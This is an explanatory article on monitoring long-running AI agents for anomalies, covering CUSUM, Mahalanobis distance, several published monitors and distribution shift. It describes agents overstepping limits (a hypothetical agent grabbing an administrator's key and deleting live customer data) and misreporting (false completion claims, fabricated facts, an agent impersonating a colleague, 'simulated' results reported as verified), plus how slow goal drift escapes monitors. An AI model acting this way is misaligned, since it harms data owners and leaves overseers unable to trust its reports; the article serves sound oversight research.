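# Anomaly detection for long-running AI agents: early warning signs, distribution mismatch and when to slow down

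## What long-running agents are and what counts as a warning sign

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, and a company's chat or database. Some agents now write software or administer computer systems for hours without anyone watching. Anomaly detection means comparing what a system does with what it normally does, and engineers have used it for decades to find card fraud and failing machinery. For agents, the aim is to notice trouble early enough for someone to step in. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated systems that monitor an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and then either stop the agent or call in a person.

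An agent works in a loop. At each step the model reads the text in front of it, writes some reasoning, takes an action and receives a result, and that result joins the text for the next step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write a run of n steps as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the instruction, r the reasoning, a the action and o the observation that comes back. Software around the model, known as the harness, assembles the text, carries out the tool calls and ends the loop. Since the model rereads its own earlier output, a wrong statement in r₃ can still steer a₃₀₀.

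An agent is more likely to make a mistake the longer it runs. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and could never repair a mistake would complete 100 steps without error in 37% of attempts, and 1,000 steps in about one attempt in 23,000. Real agents do repair mistakes, so these figures understate their chances of success, but an error rate that nobody would notice in a short chat still matters over a working day.

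Mistakes also stay in the accumulated text, or context. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to where each failure began. In 74 of those runs, the agents reused the mistaken plan or fact in later steps.

An agent's environment changes while it works, as colleagues rename files and passwords expire. These changes are one source of distribution mismatch, a gap between the conditions under which people tested an agent or its monitor and the conditions it now faces.

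Finally, the attention people can give a run does not grow with its length. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. Storing every model call and reasoning step soon becomes too expensive, and a reviewer who knows the field still has to examine whatever an automated check flags. They also report that between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65%.

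### How long agents can work

Claims about how long an agent can work mix running time with task difficulty, which is expressed in human working time. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts a claim about running time from late 2025, when the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole chat application in that time. The best-known figures for task difficulty come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and security tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent usually finishes the tasks it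 can do several times faster than a person would, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean 12 hours of unattended running.

METR estimates a time horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours and quotes a METR researcher who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". The required reliability matters just as much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, puts the same model's horizon at only about 70 minutes for an 80% chance of success. The 70-minute figure is more useful for deciding how much work to leave unwatched, though the model would still fail about one in five tasks of that length.

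Long time horizons are hard to measure because long tasks are scarce. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and on 8 May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's later update, of 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are much shorter than those measured on the benchmark.

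An agent's running time and step count aren't enough to determine how closely it needs watching. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may itself be a warning sign.

### Anomaly, error, failure and harm

An anomaly is a step, or a pattern of steps, that departs from the baseline, which is the record of normal behaviour. An error is a mistaken belief or a wrong action by the agent. A failure occurs when the agent does not accomplish its task, and a harm is damage to someone or something. All four occur in the worst runs, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can also occur alone.

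An agent that normally opens a spreadsheet in one call might one day meet a workbook with 400 sheets and make 400 calls. This is very unusual, but every call is correct. Redundant work is more concerning. Liu and colleagues count it as an anomaly when an agent goes from A to B and back to A for no reason, even if it completes the task, or when it keeps working after the task is done.

Errors can look entirely normal. An agent may misread the date on an invoice, copy the wrong date into its notes and never use it again. The fabrications in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied are more worrying. In some, an agent asserted something it had never looked up. In others, it passed a tool a dummy value, such as a file path named "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. A monitor that counts error messages would miss both kinds of fabrication.

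A task can fail even when the agent does everything right. For example, a user asks for a refundable ticket under £100, and the agent looks in the usual places and correctly reports that none exists. The cause may also lie outside the agent. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs in one public collection. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

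Harm is hardest for anomaly detection to catch when the step that causes it is routine, follows the instruction and completes the task. For example, a user might name the wrong folder to delete. The agent deletes that folder, as it has deleted hundreds before, and the user loses their photographs.

Wang and colleagues draw the lines differently. They count any breach of the specification as a failure, including an unauthorised disclosure in a run whose final answer is correct. Separating lost tasks from damage is still useful in practice, because a monitor that predicts lost tasks may be of little use against damage. The agents touched no shared or outside system in 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs.

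### A clean-up that goes wrong

In a hypothetical run, an engineer asks an agent to delete backups more than a year old from a retired project's cloud storage, gives it a key for that project, and turns to other work.

| Time | Step | What happens | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1 | The agent starts deleting old backups, as asked | Normal work |
| 09:52 | 41 | A folder on its list, "exports", is missing; a colleague moved it last week | First visible sign (an anomaly) |
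| 09:53–09:58 | 42–47 | The agent repeats the same request six times | Earliest possible alarm |
| 10:00 | 48 | It searches the whole company's storage, finds another team's "exports" and notes that this is the missing folder | Onset (an error) |
| 10:08 | 54 | A listing shows that files in the folder changed this morning; the agent carries on | Evidence against the error |
| 10:20 | 60 | Its key does not work there, so it takes an administrator's key from a configuration file and uses it | A much clearer alarm |
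| 10:32 | 66 | It deletes the folder, which holds live customer data | Harm |
| 10:40 | 70 | It reports that the clean-up is complete | Failure, since the old folder still exists |
| 11:15 | – | Customers complain | A person notices |

Onset is the step at which a run starts to go wrong, here step 48. The first visible sign comes seven steps earlier, when the agent has done nothing wrong, since the folder really is missing. Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure or harm it warns of. An alarm triggered by the use of the administrator's key leaves 12 minutes before the deletion. An alarm triggered by the sixth retry would leave 34 minutes, but it would often be false because agents also retry in many healthy runs when a network is slow.

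Whether 12 minutes is enough depends on who or what has to respond and whether the action can be undone. A harness that suspends the key automatically needs seconds, while an engineer in a meeting may need an hour. Partnership on AI lists deleting or overwriting data, making payments and sending messages among irreversible actions. If the agent had moved the folder to a recycle bin, the complaint at 11:15 would still have come in time to save the data.

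Onset tends to come earlier in real failures than in this invented one. Among the 88 runs for which Wang and colleagues could compare positions, the median onset came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between onset and visible symptom was 67% of the run. Most of these runs were short, though, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps. It is unclear how far this pattern holds for runs of a day or more. A language model also annotated the runs, and no human checked the records. In 59% of runs, the onset it marked was within one step of the mistake that human labellers had called decisive.

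One case they describe is close to the storage example. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a third person, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the run. Because waiting is ordinary behaviour, a monitor can recognise it as a warning sign only by counting how many turns it lasts.

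### Who can notice

The agent itself is closest to the evidence because its context still holds the instruction, its own reasoning and every result, including the listing that showed fresh files at 10:08. But it reads that listing with the note from 10:00 already in its context, and it can't see other runs, which would show that six identical retries are rare. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of their 95 failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure became visible, and in 32 of those the contradiction was there even before the error. Agents acted on it in seven of the 68 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

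An automated monitor uses telemetry, which is what a harness can record from outside the model: tool calls, results, error messages and timing. It can compare a run with thousands of others, and fatigue doesn't affect it. In the storage run, it could check whether the agent was using the key the engineer granted. Liu and colleagues propose a monitor that runs inside the agent's loop. At fixed intervals, it reads the run so far and classifies it as normal or anomalous. If the run is anomalous, the monitor also gives the number of the first bad step, so that the harness can halt the agent and return it to the state before that step. Some monitors are judge models, which are language models that assess another model's steps. Monitors usually lack information that was never recorded, such as the fact that a colleague had moved the folder.

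A person can have that knowledge. The colleague could have resolved the matter at 09:53 with one sentence if anyone had asked. But people are short of time and often learn of trouble from its effects. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They expect people who review agents to face the same problem as security analysts, who already get thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

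### Counting right and wrong alarms

A false alarm is an alarm on a healthy run. A missed warning is a failing run that got no alarm, or whose alarm led to no adequate response. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs in a week, of which 50 fail, and its monitor raises an alarm on 80 runs, 40 of them failing. The company then has 40 false alarms and at least 10 missed warnings, plus one for each failing run whose alarm led to no adequate response.

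- **Recall** is the share of failing runs that the monitor flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged runs that really are failing: 40 of 80, or 50%.

The other 40 alarms are false, and each one wastes somebody's time or interrupts good work. Ten failing runs trigger no alarm. If the staff ignore some of the 40 correct alarms, those runs count as missed warnings too, though recall stays at 80%.

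An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, a recall of 31%. No response in any of the 95 runs fully removed the mistaken plan or fact. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it. Because every run in the sample failed, the study cannot show how often healthy runs contain similar-looking contradictions, so the precision of a monitor based on them would be unknown.

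Recall and precision both depend on the threshold, the score at which a monitor raises its alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_failing > s_healthy) + ½ P(s_failing = s_healthy)

If two failing runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one failing and one healthy run. The failing run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every failing run scores higher than every healthy one.

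AUROC doesn't measure how early a monitor gives a warning unless the evaluator fixes the step at which the monitor must give its score. A monitor could flag every run like the storage clean-up a minute after the deletion, which was 10:33 in that case, and still reach an AUROC of 1.

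## Measuring departure from normal behaviour within a run

To warn before a deletion, a monitor needs a score that it can update at every step. It can get one by learning what healthy runs look like and measuring how far the current run has moved away from them. This is called one-class detection, because the monitor learns only from healthy examples. It suits agents because a company collects successful runs in the course of ordinary work, while someone has to read through each failed run to label where it went wrong. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous. A one-class monitor can also react to a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. But it measures only how unusual a step is, so the agent that correctly made 400 calls to open a workbook would probably set it off.

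*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a one-class monitor in enough detail to follow it from a single step to an alarm. It is a single-author preprint based mostly on small models and planted faults, so its detection rates warrant more caution than its design.

### From a step to a surprise score

The monitor first turns each step into a list of numbers, 43 in the basic version. Thirty-two of these summarise the text. A fixed formula sorts every group of three consecutive characters into one of 32 slots, so texts with similar wording get similar numbers. Four more describe how uncertain the model was about the words it produced. The remaining seven record the type of action, how long the step took, how much output it produced and whether there was an error.

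Next, the monitor predicts the numbers for the coming step from the steps so far. Dubey uses an echo-state network, which has fixed random internal connections and keeps a fading trace of past inputs. Dubey trains only the last layer, which turns that trace into a prediction, using healthy runs. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network. The speed matters because operators have to refit the monitor for each new deployment.

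When the step arrives, the monitor compares it with the prediction. Suppose that it expected a tool call to take 2 seconds and the call took 5, and that its predictions of timing on healthy runs are typically off by 1.5 seconds. The scaled error is 3/1.5 = 2. If the output was also 300 characters longer than expected, but predictions of length are typically off by 600, that scaled error is only 0.5. Without the scaling, 300 characters would swamp 3 seconds. The surprise score q is the largest squared scaled error among the measurements:

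q_t = max over d of ((x̂_t,d − x_t,d) / σ_d)²

where x is the measured value, x̂ the predicted value, σ the typical error on healthy runs, and d runs over the measurements. In this example q is 4. Dubey averages q over several networks with different random connections and then puts it on a standard scale, z, on which an ordinary healthy step lies near zero.

The whole calculation takes under a millisecond per step and needs no language model calls or access to the model's internals. Removing the four uncertainty numbers, which some providers don't supply, made no measurable difference to AUROC on the four datasets where Dubey tried it.

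### Adding up small deviations

A run that has gone wrong may produce many mildly surprising steps and no startling one. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with S_0 = 0

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation. On a typical healthy step, z is below k, so the sum falls, and taking the maximum with zero keeps it from going negative. Without that floor, the sum could fall far below zero during a long healthy stretch, and a later fault would take longer to detect.

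With k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 2.5, six steps might look like this:

| Step | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at step 6 although no single z reaches 2. Five scores in a row well above the allowance are much less likely to be chance than a single score of 1.4.

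Dubey keeps a separate sum for each of three channels (text, uncertainty and actions) and raises the alarm when the largest sum crosses the threshold. A fault that affects only the four uncertainty numbers would otherwise be lost in an average over all 43 numbers. Separating the channels mattered more than using an echo-state network. A conventional recurrent network with the same three sums outperformed the echo-state version.

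Dubey takes healthy runs that were not used to train the monitor and records the highest value the sum reached in each. The threshold is then set so that only a chosen share of these peaks, the false-alarm budget, exceeds it. With 100 healthy runs and a budget of 5%, the threshold lies just below the fifth-highest peak. The budget applies to runs of roughly the same length as those in the sample, because a longer run has more chances to exceed the threshold.

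### Judging each step on its own

The simpler alternative is to measure how far each step lies from the average healthy step and to forget it once the next one arrives. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the list of numbers for the step, μ the average over healthy steps, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together.

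The covariance matrix makes the Mahalanobis distance sensitive to unusual combinations of measurements. Suppose longer outputs usually take longer to produce, with a correlation of 0.8 between length and time. A step that is two standard deviations above average in both length and time has a distance of 2.1. A step that is just as long but two standard deviations faster than average has a distance of 6.3. Each measurement is equally unusual in both steps, but the second distance is larger because a very long output that arrives very quickly doesn't fit the healthy pattern.

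This distance is memoryless, meaning it does not accumulate over steps. With a threshold of 2, it would raise no alarm in the six-step example, or in a longer run whose scores all stayed below 2. However, a single extreme step would trigger an alarm immediately.

Factories have faced the same choice for decades. The Shewhart chart, a standard quality-control tool, compares each new measurement with fixed limits. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that, for a given rate of false alarms, this chart has the highest probability of catching a change at the moment it occurs. It is slower than CUSUM to detect small, persistent changes because it discards past measurements. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a statistical software manual, says CUSUM is better at detecting shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and quotes a 1976 estimate that it detects a shift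 of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart.

### What the theory of CUSUM guarantees

Every detection rule trades delay against false alarms, because a lower threshold detects real changes sooner but also raises more alarms from noise. Theorists measure false alarms by the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. They then look for the rule with the shortest delay among those with the same average.

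Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 as a practical rule, without proving that it was the best one. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the first proof of this kind. He measured worst-case delay, which is the average delay for the least favourable moment of change and the least favourable history before it. He showed that no rule can do appreciably better than CUSUM on this measure when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the restriction to rare false alarms by proving that a slightly modified CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay for any required time between false alarms.

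The theory also gives the size of the allowance k. In its standard form, CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an observation is after the change with how probable it was before. If healthy scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fault raises the mean to δ, the log-likelihood ratio is

log(f₁(z) / f₀(z)) = δ(z − δ/2)

where f₀ and f₁ are the distributions before and after the change. For δ = 1 this is z − 0.5, so the worked example uses the best possible rule for detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

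For rare false alarms, Xie and colleagues give an approximation of the average delay:

delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / D(f₁‖f₀)

Here D(f₁‖f₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. For the normal distributions above, it equals δ²/2. If a monitor may raise one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average, the delays come out as follows:

| Shift in the average score | Approximate delay |
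|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 3 or 4 steps |
| 1 standard deviation | 14 steps |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 55 steps |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,400 steps |

Halving the size of the shift quadruples the detection delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer has a much smaller effect, lengthening the delay from about 14 steps to about 18 for a shift of one standard deviation. If a run ends within three steps of the fault, however, little evidence can accumulate unless the fault is large.

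These guarantees assume that the observations are independent, that they follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and that both distributions are known. Agents satisfy none of these assumptions. Each step of a run depends on the ones before it, although the errors of a good next-step predictor depend on each other less than the raw measurements do. We also don't know in advance what the scores will look like after an unspecified fault. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, make the same point about change detection in general, and treat the simple setting, in which the distribution after the change is known, as a benchmark for the best achievable performance. In one model with dependent data, described in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, it was an open question whether CUSUM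 was optimal even for very rare false alarms, and it performed poorly in simulations. The theorems are a good reason to try CUSUM on agents, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works there.

### How Dubey's monitor performed

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small local models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. It is unclear how many of the runs involved live agents using real tools. The count is 770 in the preprint's list of contributions, but all 2,823 in its main results section.

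Detection depended strongly on the type of fault. Across nine datasets of real runs, the monitor caught these shares of the runs with planted faults:

| Fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping, where the agent keeps repeating itself | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade, a chain of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine datasets |
| Goal drift, where the agent turns to a different goal | 66–86% in four of the five datasets that contain it |
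| Malformed data in a tool's result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document returned by a tool | 0–20% |

The faults at the top of the table change what the agent does, so a behaviour monitor can detect them. But when a tool returns the wrong document, the agent reads it, cites it and carries on as it would with the right one. Dubey added nine measurements of content, such as how well a result matches the query and whether its format is valid. Over ten datasets, these measurements raised the detection of content faults from 27% to 58%. A wrong figure in a valid format still cannot be detected without an outside source to compare it with.

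The pattern also appears in ATBench, a public collection of safe and unsafe runs that Dubey did not build. The monitor flagged 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of those in which the agent used more privilege than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. In the storage clean-up, the monitor would therefore be more likely to flag the use of the administrator's key than the routine-looking deletion.

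Planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. In Dubey's illustrations, the alarm comes one step after a planted fault begins, which suggests an abrupt change. Dubey also tested natural failures by running 30 tasks with the model set to give more random output, and 11 failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, which a trivial check of the last step catches every time. Three contained made-up counts, and the monitor caught one of those three. Over all the natural failures, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to score failing runs as *more* normal than healthy ones. Eleven failures are too few for a firm estimate, and the baseline came from runs with less random output. But taking the baseline at the same setting did not solve the problem, because the monitor then raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

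### When accumulation pays

Dubey's most useful comparison is between accumulation and the Mahalanobis distance on 1,002 runs with planted faults. The accumulating monitor caught 645 of them and the Mahalanobis distance 429. Its advantage grew with the number of steps left in the run after onset:

| Steps left after onset | Advantage of accumulation in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | +0.09 |
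| 4 to 8 | +0.14 |
| 9 or more | +0.40 |

An advantage of +0.40 means that accumulation caught 40 more faulty runs in every hundred. This agrees with the theory that small shifts take many observations to detect. The need for many observations also seems to explain why the monitor caught 38% of the faults in Gemini's runs but 57% in comparable runs of a small local model. Gemini's faulty runs lasted a median of four steps after the fault began, compared with eight for the local model's. Among runs with the same number of steps left, the monitor caught faults at nearly the same rate for both models.

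The order was reversed on two datasets of short runs, where a variant of the Mahalanobis distance ranked failing runs above healthy ones more reliably (AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78, and 0.67 against 0.56). The two methods also catch partly different runs. Of the 1,002 runs, 57 set off only the Mahalanobis distance and 273 set off only the accumulating monitor. Dubey combined the two methods, using weights learned from labelled failures. The combination had a slightly higher average AUROC across all datasets than either method alone (0.83 against 0.80 and 0.81), but on seven of the eight datasets it was no better than the better single method. Combining them is a sensible default for someone who doesn't know how long failures will last, although it gives up the advantage of needing no labels.

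In AFTraj-2K, a collection from another research group, only 53 of 771 failed runs left nine steps to work with. The accumulating monitor caught 51% of those failures, while the Mahalanobis distance caught 17%. But 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of onset, and neither method caught any of them. Over the whole collection, the accumulating monitor detected 4.8% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%, which is about what random alarms would achieve. Its AUROC of 0.745, which doesn't depend on the threshold, makes it look much better.

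In the failures that Wang and colleagues traced, the median gap between onset and visible symptom was 5.5 steps, which is in the range where Dubey found a modest benefit. This kind of monitor should work better on agents that run for hours than on the short tasks used to test it, because evidence has more time to build up, but this is still a guess. Even Dubey's longer runs had a median of eight steps after onset, so these data don't show whether the advantage keeps growing over hundreds of steps or whether false alarms offset it.

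### Why slow goal drift escapes

Dubey found that every monitor in the study that measures surprise at each step missed slow goal drift, although CUSUM adds up small deviations and so might seem ideal for an agent that wanders off its task little by little. The 66–86% detection rates for goal drift are for abrupt changes of goal.

An agent asked to summarise complaints about a phone's battery might move on to complaints about the charger, then to accessories in general, and after 50 steps be writing a market survey. If the text moves a tenth of a typical prediction error further from its starting point at each step, it is five typical errors away by step 50. But the predictor works from the latest steps, which have already drifted, so the drift raises each step's surprise by only a tenth of a typical error. If z rises from 0 to 0.1 and the allowance k is 0.5, the sum stays close to zero however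 long the run continues.

Reducing the allowance k doesn't help much. With k at 0.05, a shift of 0.1 would accumulate, but so would normal fluctuations, and the threshold would have to rise to keep false alarms down. By the approximation above, the average delay in detecting such a shift is about 1,400 steps. Xie and colleagues plot an example with a shift of 0.1 after observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects it 60 observations later, which is lucky compared with the average. When they lower the threshold to 1 to react faster, CUSUM raises a false alarm at observation 112.

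The Mahalanobis distance can miss the drift for a different reason. It compares the text with the average healthy step rather than the latest one, so in principle the drift should show. But if the company's agents also write market surveys when asked to, a market survey step is normal in general and wrong only for this instruction.

The monitor needs to compare the run with its beginning. Dubey's larger set of measurements includes each step's similarity to the original task and the run's consistency with itself. Self-consistency was the only signal that detected slow drift, and it did so weakly. A judge model can compare a step with the instruction directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, caught all 21 runs with goal drift in a labelled sample but only 55% of faulty runs of all types, and every check requires a model call.

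### Comparing the whole plan with the task

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, builds the comparison with the task into the detector itself. Advani first tried the obvious shortcut of turning every step into numbers, averaging them over the run and looking for unusual averages. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.69, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

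One bad step among ten good ones hardly moves the average, which is the same dilution that Dubey avoids by keeping the channels separate.

*Trajectory Guard* instead uses two networks side by side. One turns the task into a list of 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers of its own, and then tries to reconstruct the original steps from them. Training on 5,752 good runs pursues two aims at once:

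L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive part rewards the networks for placing a task close to its own run and far from the runs of other tasks, which teaches the detector to recognise whether a plan fits the request. The reconstruction part rewards an accurate copy of the steps, which teaches the detector how valid sequences usually go. A plan with an odd order or a nonsensical step is therefore hard to reconstruct. F1 on the validation data was 0.92 with both parts, 0.82 with the contrastive part alone and 0.75 with reconstruction alone.

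To create anomalies for testing, Advani had OpenAI's GPT-5 insert one to three bad steps into good runs. In one example, a phone company's customer wants to check roaming charges and upgrade a phone, and the altered plan adds a search for new apps to download. The detector's F1 on such runs was 0.88 in one dataset and 0.94 in the other. It took 32 milliseconds per check on a graphics processor, compared with more than half a second for judge models. The best judge, Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, had a slightly higher F1 over both datasets, 0.95 compared with the detector's 0.92.

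GPT-5 wrote both the anomalies in these tests and those Advani used to choose the alarm threshold, so the detector may be partly tuned to the kinds of bad steps GPT-5 writes. On data from outside sources, recall was 0.86 for 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 0.92 for 184 failures of multi-agent systems. But neither collection contains a healthy run, so these results can't show how close *Trajectory Guard* comes to flagging everything, which would give a recall of 1.

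The detector has two further problems with long-running agents. It scores a complete sequence, so it is better for checking a plan before the agent carries it out than for monitoring the agent as it works. It also has to compress every run into 128 numbers, regardless of length. The storage clean-up took 70 steps, and F1 already falls from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, because long but valid sequences become hard to reconstruct and start to look anomalous.

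### Finding the bad step in a failed run

Yeh and colleagues use one-class learning to find which steps of a failed run contributed to the failure. Their method, OAT, uses hidden states instead of telemetry. Hidden states are the internal numbers a language model computes while it writes. They trained OAT on about 80% of 103 successful runs of a tool-using agent and used the rest to set the threshold. OAT represents each step as a point in a 64-dimensional space and each run as a path through that space.

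OAT learns how such paths usually develop. A small network estimates in which direction and how fast the path moves at each moment, and the movements add up to an expected course. The model also receives the actual steps as it goes, because several different routes can lead to success and a single fixed course would treat most of them as errors. The anomaly score of step t is the squared distance between the actual point h and the expected point ĥ:

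e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²

The threshold is the score that 20% of the steps in the held-out successful runs exceed. This is a form of conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out normal examples without assuming any particular distribution.

On 88 failed runs of the same agent, which the researchers labelled by hand, OAT had a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.44. GPT-5, given the run and asked to name the faulty steps, had an F1 of 0.18, but this is a weak baseline because picking one step at random gave 0.26. Two standard anomaly detectors that score each step on its own both reached 0.41, so modelling the whole path added little. The runs averaged only seven steps, and Dubey's evidence suggests that taking earlier steps into account helps least in short runs.

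On 184 longer failed runs of other agents, OAT's F1 fell to between 0.21 and 0.23, while GPT-5's was 0.15. OAT's AUROC was 0.76. This is the chance that a faulty step scores above a sound one in the same failed run, so it isn't comparable with Dubey's AUROC for whole runs.

Yeh and colleagues describe OAT as fast enough for real-time use, since it scores a run in 7 to 16 milliseconds once the hidden states are available. But the published method needs a finished run, because it places each step according to its share of the whole run and draws a smooth curve through all the steps, including later ones. An operator would have to redesign those parts before OAT could raise an alarm during a run.

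The threshold would also have to change. It flags a fifth of normal steps, which is acceptable when an engineer already knows that a run has failed and wants a short list of steps to check. A live alarm with the same threshold would go off in about 79% of healthy seven-step runs, if the steps were independent. The false flags also make one of the paper's results hard to assess. In 68% of the runs from other agents, the first flagged step came before the decisive mistake that annotators had marked, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign that OAT finds the onset of the failure. Some early flags would occur by chance, because so many normal steps are above the threshold.

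They acknowledge that an anomalous step need not be the cause of a failure, and that a step that causes one may look normal. In one run where OAT missed the root cause, its scores rose gradually over a series of poor plans and peaked when the agent described the failure. An engineer who went back only to the highest-scoring step would have kept the plans that led to the failure.

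## When the baseline no longer fits

A baseline describes past runs, so it helps only while new runs resemble them. Distribution mismatch can arise on the agent's side, when the agent meets conditions that its training and tests did not include, like the moved folder in the storage clean-up. This also happened with an OpenAI model for long tasks, which failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. Mismatch can also arise on the monitor's side, when the agent is doing fine but the monitor compares it with the wrong baseline. If a company switches to a model that writes longer explanations, every step may look surprising, and the monitor will then raise alarms even though the agent does its job as well as before.

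Surprise scores can rise because the agent is in unfamiliar conditions or because the monitor has the wrong baseline. The operator needs other evidence to tell which is the case, and so whether to supervise the agent more closely or give the monitor new data.

### Telling a changed agent from changed work

The simplest way to tell whether the agent or its work has changed is for the operator to give the agent a fixed set of test tasks every day or after every update. If the agent starts handling them differently, the agent has changed. If it handles them as before but its anomaly scores on live work rise, the work has probably changed. The test tasks should use saved copies of tool results, because otherwise a change in a tool would look like a change in the agent.

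*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, turns this comparison into a number:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome the system chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 12 of 200 test requests lead to a different type of outcome after an update, D is 6%. Some of the 12 may be improvements, so the operator can use D only to find requests to inspect. D also doesn't change when a wrong answer replaces a right one, since both count as answering.

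Companies that rent a model from a provider need to test it for changes because it can change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a very cheap test, which requests a single word fragment and records the probabilities the model gives to the possible choices. The researchers ran this test every hour for more than four months on 189 services from 10 providers and found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. They asked two of the providers about the changes. Neither would share details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed, and a shift in these probabilities may have no effect on an agent's work.

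A real shift can also be harmless. If a company starts serving customers in Portugal, the text of many runs will look different, but the agent may handle Portuguese well. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) likewise note that when a physical system with learned components detects unfamiliar conditions, this doesn't by itself imply that anything unsafe has happened.

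An operator who cares only about harmful shifts can track the error rate instead. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) estimates this rate by combining a limited number of human labels with many labels from a language model. In a test on question answering, the share of false alarms stayed below the 15% limit. But the true error rate crossed the acceptable level at time step 280, and the alarm came only at about step 500. That delay might be tolerable in question answering, but it is far too long for an agent that deletes files.

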